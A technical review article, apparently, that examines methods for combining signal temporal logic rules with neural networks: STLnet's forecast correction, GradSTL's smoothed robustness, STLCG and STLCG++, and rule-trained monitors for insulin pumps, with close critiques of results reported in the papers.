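For each rule, Ma and colleagues generated 50,000 sequences that were meant to obey it and divided them into five subsets. They trained on 95% of a subset, tested on the remaining 5%, and repeated this five times per subset, for 25 runs in total. They used an LSTM and a transformer. The table shows the satisfaction rate for the plain network and the student, and the root-mean-square error for the plain network, the student and the teacher. The teacher's satisfaction rate was always 100%. Errors are comparable only within a cell of the table.

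| Rule | LSTM: satisfaction | LSTM: error | Transformer: satisfaction | Transformer: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.00% → 98.34% | 0.026 / 0.025 / 0.025 | 27.76% → 89.48% | 0.045 / 0.031 / 0.031 |
| 2 | 75.61% → 97.78% | 94.3 / 90.0 / 90.2 | 49.44% → 76.08% | 105.2 / 111.7 / 111.7 |
| 3 | 75.47% → 87.69% | 4.214 / 4.209 / 4.209 | 52.96% → 60.70% | 4.340 / 4.339 / 4.339 |
| 4 | 56.68% → 83.09% | 0.309 / 0.230 / 0.229 | 0.36% → 51.00% | 0.124 / 0.135 / 0.135 |
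| 5 | 0.84% → 75.64% | 2.188 / 1.151 / 1.162 | 8.88% → 50.20% | 2.196 / 1.805 / 1.804 |
| 6 | 59.54% → 61.85% | 8.603 / 8.532 / 7.122 | 20.08% → 20.32% | 8.156 / 8.326 / 2.657 |

The LSTM improves most on Rule 5. In these data, each value is 1 at one step and 0 at all the others. A network that assigns equal probability to all 20 steps minimizes its average error by forecasting about 0.05 at every step, which is far below 0.99. The plain LSTM seems to have done this. Ma and colleagues report a violation of −463.5 for it, which is far too large to be an average for values between 0 and 1. If it is the total over the 500 test sequences of a run, the typical forecast peaked between 0.05 and 0.06.

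The student's error was about half that of the plain LSTM. Guessing the step at random would have raised the error, so the timing must have been partly predictable from the input, and the extra loss term helped the network predict it.

The student learned almost nothing about rule 6. The teacher still obeyed the rule every time, and with the transformer it cut the error by two thirds, so the improvement came entirely from the correction step. Ma and colleagues attribute the student's result to the small share of unusual cases in the training data, although they say every sequence contains a spike. Their formula for this rule also seems to be missing a "not", because all the sequences they generated would break it as printed.

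They write that STLnet lowered the error on all six rules. It did for the LSTM, but the transformer's error rose by 6% on rule 2 and by 9% on rule 4, and its student also did slightly worse on rule 6. The plain transformer had the lower error on rule 4 even though it broke the rule in more than 99% of cases. A wave that goes slightly above 1 breaks the rule but adds very little error.

The final correction can add error. If a rule sets a fixed range for each value and the true values lie inside it, every correction moves the forecast towards the truth. Rules that use "eventually" don't guarantee this. If the true peak comes at step 12 but the forecast is highest at step 7, the teacher raises step 7 because that requires the smallest change, and the forecast gets worse. This may be why the LSTM teacher's error on rule 5 was slightly higher than the student's. Similarly, if a rule for a city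 required a patrol car to be near the school eventually, the corrected forecast would always include one, but possibly at the wrong hour.

### A year of air in Beijing

The real data were hourly readings of six pollutants at 130 locations in Beijing from May 2014 to April 2015. The pollutants were two sizes of fine particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone. Ma and colleagues treated each pollutant at each location as a separate variable, for a total of 780. Their rules covered reasonable ranges, changes from hour to hour, and correlations between pollutants and between locations. They describe these rules only by type, so it is hard to judge how demanding the rules were.

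The plain LSTM obeyed the rules in about 20% of cases and STLnet in more than 70% on average. For five-step forecasts, the plain LSTM and STLnet's student and teacher networks had almost the same error. The difference grew with longer forecasts, and at 18 steps STLnet reduced the error from 162 to 132. Ma and colleagues cite this 18.5% reduction in their introduction as the improvement in accuracy. When they removed part of the input data to imitate broken sensors, STLnet lowered the error by up to 14%.

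The student and the teacher had similar errors, so the gain in accuracy came from training with the rules. The final correction raised the rate of rule satisfaction and left the error roughly unchanged.

### The reviewers' objections

The four published conference reviews of Ma and colleagues' paper disagree sharply. One reviewer considered the experiments weak because they used a single real dataset and compared STLnet only with a plain LSTM. The published version includes a transformer in the synthetic tests, but the Beijing results still compare STLnet only with a plain LSTM. There is also no comparison with simpler ways of using the same rules, such as cutting off values outside their range, so it is unclear from the Beijing results how much of the gain required temporal logic.

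Another reviewer found an apparent fault in Algorithm 1, which turns a formula into a list. For "always", the procedure started with an empty list and combined each new condition with every existing entry. Since there were no entries, the list stayed empty. The procedure also uses an empty list to mark a rule that cannot be satisfied, so it would have rejected every "always" rule as impossible. The published version fixes this by starting the list with one entry, "true".

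STL was made for continuous signals, but a network's forecast has a fixed number of values at fixed times. The reviewer's most basic objection was that STL on such forecasts reduces to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". Zhiting Hu and colleagues had already combined first-order rules with student and teacher networks in 2016.

The reviewer was right about the reduction, and STLnet depends on it, since the list of alternatives contains no time operators. But the objection concerns the paper's novelty and doesn't affect the guarantee. STLnet also differs from Hu's method in that it corrects whole numerical forecasts, whereas Hu's method worked on classification and imposed its rules softly. The notation is still useful in practice because one short STL formula can stand for thousands of alternatives. After a long debate and a fourth opinion,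 the conference accepted Ma and colleagues' paper and asked them to discuss first-order logic and Hu's work more fully.

### How the list grows

Two reviewers asked how the method would handle larger rules. Ma and colleagues answer in the paper that the conversion runs only once, before training. Running it once helps when the list is long, but doesn't solve the problem of a list too long to write down.

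A rule with an "eventually" inside an "always" can expand into a very large number of alternatives. For example, a rule may require that, from each of ten successive hours, pollution fall below a limit within five readings, counting the one at that hour. Each of the ten checks can succeed in five ways, so multiplying out gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 alternatives. Rule 3 in the synthetic tests has the same form. Each of its six windows must contain a 1 and a 0, which can occur in 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so the rule expands into 25⁶, or about 244 million alternatives.

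Most of these alternatives are repeats or require more low readings than necessary. The ten-hour rule involves only 14 readings, and each alternative only specifies which of them must be low, so there can be at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different alternatives. If the hours are numbered from 0, low readings at hours 4 and 9 are enough to pass all ten checks, so an alternative that also requires a low reading at hour 6 is unnecessary. After the program deletes all the repeats and unnecessary alternatives, 61 remain.

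A program that removes repeats as it builds the list can handle this rule easily, but one that writes out the full list and then compares every pair would need about 48 trillion comparisons. For longer traces, even the shortened list grows exponentially, so the rule becomes impractical regardless of the order of the steps.

The growth comes from the list, since the rule itself is simple. A finite-state machine can check it with six states: zero to four readings since the last low one, and "failed". A program can also use the machine to find the nearest trace by going through the readings in order and keeping, for each state, only the set of changes that leads there and alters the trace least.

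### Later answers

Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025) ran into the limit in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*. They wanted to predict the remaining steps of business processes under rules such as "activity a must always be followed at some point by activity b". They translated these rules into STL and tried STLnet, but it ran out of memory while building the list. They explain that STL windows are usually short, whereas each operator in their rules covers the whole trace.

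Another approach turns the rules into finite-state machines and uses them to compute a training loss. The machine for "a, then at some point b" has two states, however long the trace is. On a dataset of sepsis cases with 40% noise, the loss raised the share of a transformer's predictions that obeyed the rules from 63.2% to 99.1%, and the predictions became slightly more similar to the real sequences. On another dataset, where 99.6% of the predictions already obeyed the rules, the same setting raised the share to 100% but lowered the similarity to the real sequences from 93.4% to 81.7%. The loss is a soft constraint, so it doesn't guarantee that predictions will obey the rules.

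Finite-state machines suit named activities better than STLnet does. A pollution reading can be adjusted slightly to obey a rule, but a sequence of activities can change only by swapping, adding or removing an activity. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) also consider the student and teacher scheme hard to apply to such data, and train with a loss based on finite-state machines. These machines can also become large. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) avoid them by replacing true and false with degrees between 0 and 1 and evaluating the formula directly along the trace. Their method scaled much better than the leading method based on finite-state machines, at similar accuracy, but their task was to classify image sequences, and again the rule only guides training.

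Research on trace repair stays closer to STLnet's teacher because it still looks for the nearest trace that obeys the rule. Its standard tool is mixed-integer programming, in which a solver handles both yes-or-no decisions and ordinary numbers. The ten-hour rule then needs 14 decisions, one for whether each reading is low, and ten conditions that each require at least one "yes" among five readings. This avoids writing out the combinations, but the solver's time still grows exponentially in the worst case. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (2022) reduces the number of decisions further. In its encoding, the number of decisions for an "or" grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and an "and" needs none.

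In *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees*, Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues (2025) repaired the recorded flight of a drone that had broken the rules for landing on a ship. The repaired flight also had to follow a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, so that the drone could fly it. With 1,014 samples, the complete encoding ran out of memory and a simplified version took 2,200 seconds. Repairing only the faulty segments took 30 seconds.

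For the full recording of more than 25,000 samples, they chose in advance the moment at which each "eventually" should come true, starting with the moment where the flight came closest to obeying the rule. This leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve, and the repair took 362 seconds. In STLnet's terms, this means trying a few promising alternatives instead of comparing them all. The repaired trace obeys the rule, but it may not be the one nearest to the original recording.

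*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) narrows the search in another way for cars about to break a traffic rule. It keeps the planned path up to a branching point and replaces only the rest. It chooses that point by finding the last moment before the violation from which a lawful path still exists.

Repair at these speeds would be too slow for training STLnet, which corrects forecasts in every round. At 30 seconds each, repairing the 9,500 training sequences of a single synthetic run would take 79 hours per round, though those sequences are far shorter than the drone's flight. Repairing the training data once before training is more practical. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) does this for robots, using the method of Schirmer and colleagues to repair faulty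 demonstrations before learning from them.

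## A robot's path learned from a differentiable temporal rule

STLnet corrects a forecast after the network has produced it. Another approach puts robustness into the training loss, so that training pushes the output towards obeying the rule. This needs no list of alternatives, because a program can calculate robustness directly from the formula. However, robustness is built from minimums and maximums, which are difficult to train on. GradSTL, which Chevallier and colleagues published in 2025, replaces them with smooth functions and comes with computer-checked proofs. Its main test is a medical robot's path through a patient's room.

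### Why exact robustness trains badly

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable number, the training program calculates a derivative, the rate at which the loss changes with that number. The list of these derivatives is called the gradient. The program then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the water tank example, the robustness of "always below 5 m" was 0.3, the margin at minute 2. A small increase in that margin raises the robustness by the same amount, and a small change in any other margin has no effect, so the derivative is 1 at minute 2 and 0 everywhere else. Similarly, if a robot's path crosses three obstacles, each training step moves only the sample that is deepest inside one of them. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) adds that a single noisy reading can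 determine the whole score.

The minimum has no derivative where two margins tie for smallest. If the margins at minutes 1 and 2 were both 0.3, lowering either one would lower the robustness, but raising only one would leave it unchanged. Near such a tie, a tiny change in the trace can move the whole gradient from one reading to another.

### Smooth replacements

GradSTL uses these two functions:

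smooth max(a, b) = γ ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

smooth min(a, b) = −smooth max(−a, −b)

The positive number γ controls the smoothing, and both functions approach the exact maximum and minimum as γ shrinks to zero. For more than two values, the program applies the functions repeatedly, which gives γ times the logarithm of the sum over all the values. With γ = 0.1, the smooth minimum of the tank's five margins is 0.27 instead of 0.3, and the gradient now reaches other readings.

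| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − level | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Derivative, exact minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative, smooth minimum | 0.005 | 0.264 | 0.718 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |

A larger γ spreads the gradient over more readings but makes the score less accurate. Similar functions are still common in training losses. For example, *LogiC-Diff* (2026) uses a smoothed robustness score to train security properties into AI-controlled physical systems.

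### Traces with irregular gaps

Many sensors report at irregular intervals, and an engineer may want more samples where a violation is likely. GradSTL handles irregularly sampled traces by subtracting the time elapsed since the last sample from both ends of the time window as it moves through the trace. A sample counts if the shifted window contains zero. Chevallier and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "eventually[5,10] v > 20".

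| Sample time | 0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 28.2 |
| Shifted window | 5 to 10 | 2.7 to 7.7 | 1.1 to 6.1 | −2.7 to 2.3 | −4.1 to 0.9 | not reached |
| Does the sample count? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The program stops after 9.1 because the next sample comes 2.3 later and only 0.9 of the window is left. Neither of the two samples in the window exceeds 20, so the rule is false, even though v reaches 28.2 shortly afterwards. If one timed rule contains another, the inner rule starts a new window at each sample.

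Irregular gaps can also leave a window with no samples in it. Suppose the rule is "always[1,2] A" and the samples come at times 0 and 5. Under the standard definition the rule is true, because no sample in the window breaks it. The step-by-step procedure in the paper returns false, although Chevallier and colleagues describe the procedure and the definition as equivalent. False is the more cautious answer for a safety rule, but it means that missing data can produce a violation.

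### Proofs and generated code

Chevallier and colleagues wrote the definitions in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a small set of trusted rules. They proved two main theorems, both by induction on the size of the formula and the length of the trace.

- Soundness: if the smoothed robustness has a positive limit as γ goes to zero, the trace obeys the rule, and if the limit is negative, the trace breaks it. A limit of zero decides nothing.
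- Correct derivative: for every γ above zero, GradSTL's derivative function gives the true derivative of the smoothed robustness.

Isabelle then translated the definitions into OCaml, a programming language, through a thin layer of trusted rules. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, calls the OCaml code to compute both the robustness and its derivative, so nobody has to program the logic by hand. Hand-written code can differ from the mathematics behind it. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that the code for a 2020 system by Innes and Ramamoorthy was incomplete and did not match their paper.

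The proofs are about real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited range and precision, and e^(a/γ) can exceed that range if γ is very small. In the same earlier paper, the group rewrote the smooth maximum to use the difference between the two values, which helps when both are large. But the printed version factors out the smaller value, which leaves a positive exponent. With γ = 0.001 and two values that differ by 1, the program would have to calculate e^1000, which is too large for ordinary double precision. Factoring out the larger value would make the exponent negative and prevent the overflow.

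### The medical robot

The robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient in bed and return to its dock. It must spend five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside, keep below a speed limit, and avoid the desk, the chair and the bed. In STL, the rule is

always[0,50] (speed below limit, and outside desk, chair and bed) and
eventually[0,50] ( always[0,5] at cabinet and
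eventually[0,50] ( always[0,5] at bedside and
eventually[0,50] always[0,50] at dock ) )

The starting path joined the task locations with straight lines, some of which passed through furniture. Chevallier and colleagues sampled it at 50 points, with more of them between the cabinet and the bed, where the path crossed obstacles most often. Each point had two coordinates, from which the program calculated the speed. An optimiser then adjusted the path for 500 steps, using the derivative of the robustness. The plotted final path goes around the furniture and visits the required places, and Chevallier and colleagues conclude that it satisfies the rule. They do not report the value of γ or the final robustness.

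The experiment optimises one path for one room without a neural network. It shows that the gradient can guide a search through a complicated nested rule, but it does not test whether a trained network would plan a good path in a room it had not seen. If someone moved the desk, the 500 steps would have to be run again. The group's earlier paper trained a network, first to imitate a demonstrated path and then to also satisfy a rule. Its rules came from linear temporal logic, which counts steps instead of measuring time.

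The earlier paper also shows how an optimiser can exploit the gaps between samples. One task was to cross a plane in 50 samples without entering a disk of radius 0.1. With no speed limit, the path sped up and jumped over the disk between two samples, which satisfied the rule because every sample was outside the disk. Adding limits on speed and acceleration produced a wide arc around the disk. The medical robot also has a speed limit, but it could still cut a corner of the desk between two widely spaced samples.

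### Which smoothing error is dangerous

The soundness theorem applies in the limit where γ goes to zero and there is no smoothing, but training needs γ above zero. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) prove in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that the smooth minimum of m values can be too low by up to γ ln m. The smooth maximum can be too high by the same amount. The error is largest when all the values are equal. With γ = 0.1 and 50 equal values, it is 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39.

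If the smooth minimum is too low, a path that obeys an "always" rule by a small margin may appear to break it. A smooth maximum that is too high is more dangerous, because it can make a broken rule look satisfied. For example, if the tank's level is 4.1 m at all five readings, the exact robustness of "eventually below 4 m" is −0.1. The smooth maximum with γ = 0.1 is −0.1 + 0.1 × ln 5, or about +0.06, and this positive value wrongly indicates that the rule is satisfied.

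Smoothing also affects rules about avoiding things, because "not" turns a minimum into a maximum. A point is inside a rectangular desk when it is on the inner side of all four edges, so "outside the desk" depends on the largest of four distances. If a sample lies 5 cm inside two adjacent edges of a 1 m by 1 m desk, the exact margin for "outside the desk" is −0.05 m, but the smoothed margin with γ = 0.1 is about +0.02 m. Errors also add up in nested rules. With the same γ, the robot's three nested "eventually" operators could together raise the score by up to about 1.0.

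Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) show in *SparseMax-∂STL* that an optimiser can produce such a false positive. They simulated a small vehicle that had to stay out of a forbidden disk until it reached another region. A path that cut 1.5 cm into the disk had an exact robustness of −0.015 but a smoothed score of +0.024. When they used an optimiser to find the lowest-effort path with a smoothed score of at least zero, the resulting path went 5.8 cm into the disk.

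Spreading the gradient over too many samples can also weaken it at the ones that break the rule. In a second simulation, a robot arm briefly entered a forbidden zone and then waited just outside it. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient that fell on the samples inside the zone dropped from 22% to 4%, because the many waiting samples were nearly as close to the limit.

One remedy is to use approximations that never exceed the true robustness. Gilpin and colleagues keep the smooth minimum but replace the smooth maximum with an average that gives larger values more weight. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so a positive score proves that the samples satisfy the rule. For the tank at a constant 4.1 m, this method gives the correct score of −0.1.

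Damera and colleagues' method also stays below the true robustness, and it gives zero weight to samples far enough from the critical ones. In the arm simulation, the samples inside the zone kept the whole gradient even at 80 seconds. However, the method is more conservative and can reject a path that obeys the rule by a small margin. In 3 of 32 runs with a 40-second task, the optimiser never reached an acceptable score. Using either remedy in GradSTL would require new proofs, because GradSTL's theorems are about the original smooth functions.

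### Seconds compared with metres

GradSTL's formula for "always" has a separate problem. To decide whether a sample counts, the true-or-false version checks whether the start of the shifted window, x, is at or below zero. The numerical version replaces this check with x itself. For every sample except the last one in the window, it calculates

smooth max(x, margin of the sample)

and then takes the smooth minimum over the samples. The window start x is a time, while the margin might be in metres, so the formula compares seconds with metres.

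Without smoothing, this never turns a satisfied rule into a violated one or the reverse, but it can change the size of the score or reduce it to zero. For a window that starts immediately, x is minus the elapsed time, which limits how large a violation can appear. Suppose a sample taken 30 seconds into the window is 2 m over its limit. The sample scores −2 if the program measures time in seconds (x = −30), but −0.5 if it measures time in minutes (x = −0.5). In the second case the derivative is also zero, so training gets no signal to reduce the violation.

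At the first sample x is 0, so a violation there scores 0 whatever its size. For example, a tank at 5.5 m at minute 0 and 4 m afterwards breaks the rule "always below 5 m" by half a metre. Its exact robustness is −0.5, but the formula gives 0, or about 0.0007 with γ = 0.1. This is consistent with the soundness theorem, because the limit is zero, and a limit of zero doesn't show whether the rule is satisfied or violated. Training would hardly correct the first reading, because it receives less than 1% of the gradient it should.

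The robot starts at its dock, away from the furniture, so the first sample is unlikely to matter for the obstacles. But the check for a five-second stay starts a new window at every sample. If samples come once a second and the robot is outside the cabinet area for one sample and then inside for the next five, its recorded stay lasts only four seconds. Without smoothing, the window that begins with the outside sample gets a score of 0 instead of a negative score. A possible fix is to use time only to select samples and calculate the score from their margins alone, as the standard definition does.

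### STLCG and STLCG++

The best-known earlier tools for training with STL are STLCG (Leung and colleagues, final version 2023) and its successor, STLCG++ (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025). Both support all of STL, including "until" and nested rules, but assume that samples come at regular intervals. They measure time windows in steps, so an irregular trace must first be resampled, and the result may then depend on interpolated values.

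STLCG processes the trace backwards, one step at a time. For "eventually" over the rest of the trace, it keeps the largest value found so far and compares it with each new one. Computation grows linearly with the trace's length for "always" and "eventually", and at most quadratically for "until". Each step needs the result of the one before it, so a graphics processor, which gets its speed from doing many calculations at once, offers little advantage.

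STLCG++ removes the waiting by processing all starting times in parallel. It copies the trace into a grid with one column for each starting time, masks the entries outside the window, and takes the maximum or minimum of every column at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared STLCG++ with STLCG on six formulas and traces of up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, STLCG++ took about 95% less time with one software library and 85% less with another. On an ordinary processor it was usually faster too, but with one of the libraries "until" took about nine times as long as in STLCG, because the grid's memory use grows with the square of the trace's length, and for "until" with its cube.

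The masks can also be smooth, which lets gradient descent adjust the time window. Given noisy examples, STLCG++ can learn the interval during which a signal stays above zero, which STLCG could not do.

Chevallier and colleagues give no timings for GradSTL, but state that its running time is proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the size of the formula. That seems too optimistic for nested rules, because the printed procedure re-evaluates the inner rule from every sample. With the robot's four nested operators and 50 samples, it would check the dock condition about 293,000 times in each optimisation step, unless the code stores intermediate results. STLCG and STLCG++ avoid this by calculating each inner rule once for all starting times. GradSTL's advantages are support for irregular sampling and verified code, but STLCG++ is more practical for long, regular traces.

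### Why the constraint stays soft

Even if robustness were computed exactly, the rule would not become a hard constraint. A loss based on robustness is a penalty that training can trade against other goals, and it no longer acts once the network is in use. Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum where the rule is still broken. Chevallier and colleagues report such a case in their earlier paper, where a rule on speed made a path smoother but was not fully satisfied. Leung and colleagues state that adding an STL loss does not guarantee that the output will satisfy the rule.

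Generated paths can often break a rule even when it guides their generation directly. Kapoor and colleagues used STLCG++ to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates a path by gradually removing noise from random values. The gradient of the robustness pushed each path towards satisfying the rule as the model generated it. Only 52% of the paths satisfied one rule, and 63% satisfied another.

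A rule can instead be enforced through the controller, but this also limits which rules can be expressed. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), which converts STL rules into conditions on a robot's control commands, excludes "until", "or" and nested operators such as "eventually always", so it could not express the medical robot's task.

For a single planned path, a soft constraint may be enough, because a program can check the finished path before the robot moves. GradSTL includes an unsmoothed true-or-false evaluation for this, and a planner could reject any path that fails. A network that makes a new forecast every few minutes would need the same check on every forecast and a fallback for those that fail, such as STLnet's correction step.

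## Insulin pump monitors trained with safety rules

A penalty based on a rule can also train a network that monitors another system. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents run-time monitors for automated insulin pumps. The monitor reads the glucose sensor and the controller's command to the pump, and raises an alarm if the command is likely to lead to dangerously low or high glucose. The design assumes that the sensor is correct and the controller may be faulty.

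The 2021 monitor consisted of STL rules with thresholds fitted to each patient. In a longer journal version, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues also used the rules to train neural networks. A third system, KnowSafe, also corrects unsafe commands.

### Unsafe contexts in STL

The same command can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. Leaving the pump's rate unchanged is harmless when glucose is steady, but not when glucose is low and falling and a lot of insulin has yet to act. Zhou and colleagues describe the state by four quantities: glucose, insulin on board, and the rate of change of each. Insulin on board is the insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used, which the monitor estimates from past doses. The controller can decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin rate. They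 listed the combinations of state and command that could lead to a hazard, which gave twelve rules. One of them is

always ( glucose < target and glucose is falling and insulin on board > β and insulin on board is not falling → do not keep the rate )

where β is a threshold to be fitted to data. Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL and β is 2 units.

| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
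| Glucose (mg/dL) | 126 | 122 | 118 | 114 | 110 |
| Change since last reading | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Insulin on board (units) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Change since last reading | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Command | keep | keep | keep | keep | stop |
| Rule | obeyed | obeyed | broken | broken | obeyed |

At minutes 10 and 15, all four conditions hold and the controller keeps the insulin rate unchanged, which breaks the rule. At minute 20 the conditions still hold, but the controller stops the insulin, which complies with the rule. The trace as a whole breaks the rule because of the two earlier violations. The first alarm comes at 118 mg/dL, well inside the usual range of 70 to 180, so a monitor that checked only that range would not yet have raised an alarm. With β at 2.5 units, this rule would raise no alarm.

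The journal version states each rule as a prediction that a hazard will follow within a time T if the state and the command match the rule's conditions. A monitor cannot wait for the hazard, so it raises the alarm as soon as the conditions are met. Each check needs only the current state or an average over a recent window, and the twelve rules work like a lookup table with adjustable limits.

### Fitting the thresholds

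To find β for one patient, Zhou and colleagues simulated that patient with a faulty controller and kept the runs that ended in a hazard. For each of these they calculated r = insulin on board − β, the robustness of the condition "insulin on board > β". If r is negative, the rule misses the hazard. An optimiser then chose the β that minimises the average of

e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

The first term grows quickly when r is negative, and the second grows when the threshold is lower than it needs to be. The loss is smallest when r is about 0.5. (The journal version prints r instead of the 1 in the denominator, which would move the minimum to about 0.3.)

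Suppose three hazards began with 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 units of insulin on board. The 2021 formula puts the threshold at about 2.26, below all three. A least-squares fit would put it at the average, 2.77, and miss the first hazard. The loss leaves out the runs that ended safely, so it does not count false alarms. It limits them only by keeping the threshold close to the hazardous cases.

### Adding the rules to a network's loss

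The second use of data is to train a network that estimates whether a hazard will occur within the time T. The loss in the journal version is

loss = loss_ex + w × | y − I |

- loss_ex is the ordinary training loss (cross-entropy), which compares the network's output with what happened in the recorded run.
- y is the network's output, where 1 means "unsafe" and 0 means "safe".
- I is 1 if the recent state and command match at least one of the twelve unsafe contexts, and 0 otherwise. The rules enter here with unfitted thresholds.
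- w is the weight of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues chose it so that the two parts of the loss were of similar size.

The rules' verdict I depends only on the input, so a program can compute it without the smooth minimum and maximum that GradSTL needs.

In effect, I acts as a second label. Suppose a hazard follows in 20% of the recorded cases with a certain state and command. Without the penalty, the best output for these cases is 0.20. With w = 0.5, the best output rises to about 0.31 if a rule matches and falls to about 0.14 if none does. The penalty therefore pulls the estimate towards I, whether or not the rules are right.

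### Simulated nights with a faulty controller

Zhou and colleagues used two simulated set-ups. One paired OpenAPS, an open-source controller used by people with diabetes, with Glucosym, a simulator with models of ten real patients. The other paired a simpler controller called Basal-Bolus with ten virtual patients from the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical tests. Each run covered about 12 hours after dinner, with no further meals or exercise.

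In every run, a program introduced one temporary fault into the controller, such as freezing the glucose value or setting the insulin rate to zero or its maximum. There were 882 faults per patient, for a total of 8,820 runs in each simulator. A run counted as hazardous if a standard index of glucose risk passed a high threshold and kept rising, which happened in 34% of the runs in Glucosym and 39% in UVA-Padova. The share ranged from 7% to 92% across the Glucosym patients, and this variation is the main reason to fit thresholds to each person.

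The table gives the journal version's results, scored on each single reading. An alarm is correct if a hazard follows within a set time. The F1 score combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best value.

| Monitor | Glucosym: missed | False alarms | F1 | UVA-Padova: missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 32% | 2% | 0.72 | <1% | 7% | 0.75 |
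| Physiological model | 34% | 2% | 0.71 | 2% | <1% | 0.96 |
| Twelve rules, unfitted | 30% | 1% | 0.81 | 4% | 2% | 0.89 |
| Twelve rules, fitted | 2% | 1% | 0.96 | 3% | <1% | 0.97 |
| Plain network | 7% | 2% | 0.89 | 56% | <1% | 0.71 |
| Plain network with penalty | 5% | 2% | 0.91 | 27% | 1% | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 6% | 4% | 0.81 | 6% | <1% | 0.95 |
| LSTM with penalty | 23% | 0% | 0.86 | 17% | 0% | 0.90 |

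The fitted rules had the highest F1 score in both simulators and, at 16 microseconds per check, were about a thousand times faster than the networks. The penalty helped the plain network in both simulators, but it made the LSTM less likely to raise alarms. In Glucosym, the LSTM's F1 score rose while the share of hazards it missed almost quadrupled, which is a poor tradeoff for a safety monitor.

False alarms look more frequent when counted by run. Zhou and colleagues split each run at the moment of the fault and scored the two parts separately. Counted this way, the fitted rules gave a false alarm in 10% of the hazard-free cases in Glucosym and 6% in UVA-Padova. The LSTM with the penalty gave one in 3% and 2%, respectively.

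On average, the fitted rules raised the alarm about two hours before the hazard in the 2021 paper and about 100 minutes before it in the journal version. That leaves time to act, since insulin's effect peaks after 60 to 90 minutes.

The table is more informative than the headline comparisons. The 2021 abstract reports an F1 score "up to 1.4 times" higher than the baselines. This figure comes from the comparison with the guideline monitor in UVA-Padova, which raised false alarms on 99% of the safe readings. The journal version reports a false-alarm rate of 7% for the same kind of monitor. Its headline figure, a 4.7-fold increase, comes from a second case study on driver assistance, where the baseline missed 90% of the hazards.

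The fitted rules also need hazardous data from the same patient to perform well. They missed 27% of hazards when their thresholds came from fault-free runs. With thresholds from other patients' faulty runs, they missed 8% of hazards and raised false alarms on 8% of safe readings. Nobody can deliberately put a real patient through hundreds of insulin faults, so the data would have to come from a simulator adjusted to that patient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that moving from simulated to real patients may be difficult.

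### When the rules are wrong

Because the penalty is a soft constraint, the trained network may raise no alarm in a state that is unsafe under one of the rules. The journal version reports the networks' accuracy but not how often they contradict the rules. A designer who wants an alarm in every listed context could run the rules alongside the network and raise an alarm when either does, but this would add the rules' false alarms to the network's.

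In the driver-assistance study, an LSTM performed worse when trained with the rule penalty, and Zhou and colleagues blame the unfitted rules. Those rules by themselves raised false alarms on 29% of the safe readings. Adding the penalty lowered the LSTM's F1 score from 0.99 to 0.95 and raised its false alarms from 1% to 3% of readings, or from 5% to 18% when counted by run.

Rules that miss hazards may do similar damage. In Glucosym, the unfitted rules missed 30% of hazards, and the penalty raised the LSTM's miss rate from 6% towards 30%. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in UVA-Padova the unfitted rules missed only 4% and the LSTM still got worse.

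The twelve rules are also incomplete, because none forbids increasing insulin while glucose is above the target, however much insulin is already on board. If glucose is at 130 and falling with six units still to act, a command for more insulin matches no unsafe context. The alarm can't sound until glucose drops below the target, and by then the pump has delivered the extra dose. During training, the value of I would be 0 for this command, so the penalty would push the network towards classifying it as safe.

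Zhou and colleagues tested a related weakness by simulating an attacker who knows the rules and interferes only when no unsafe context applies. These attacks caused no hazards when the monitor used fitted thresholds. But in the driving study, they succeeded when the threshold for the time gap to the car in front was too short. The researchers warn in the journal version that a missing rule could have the same effect.

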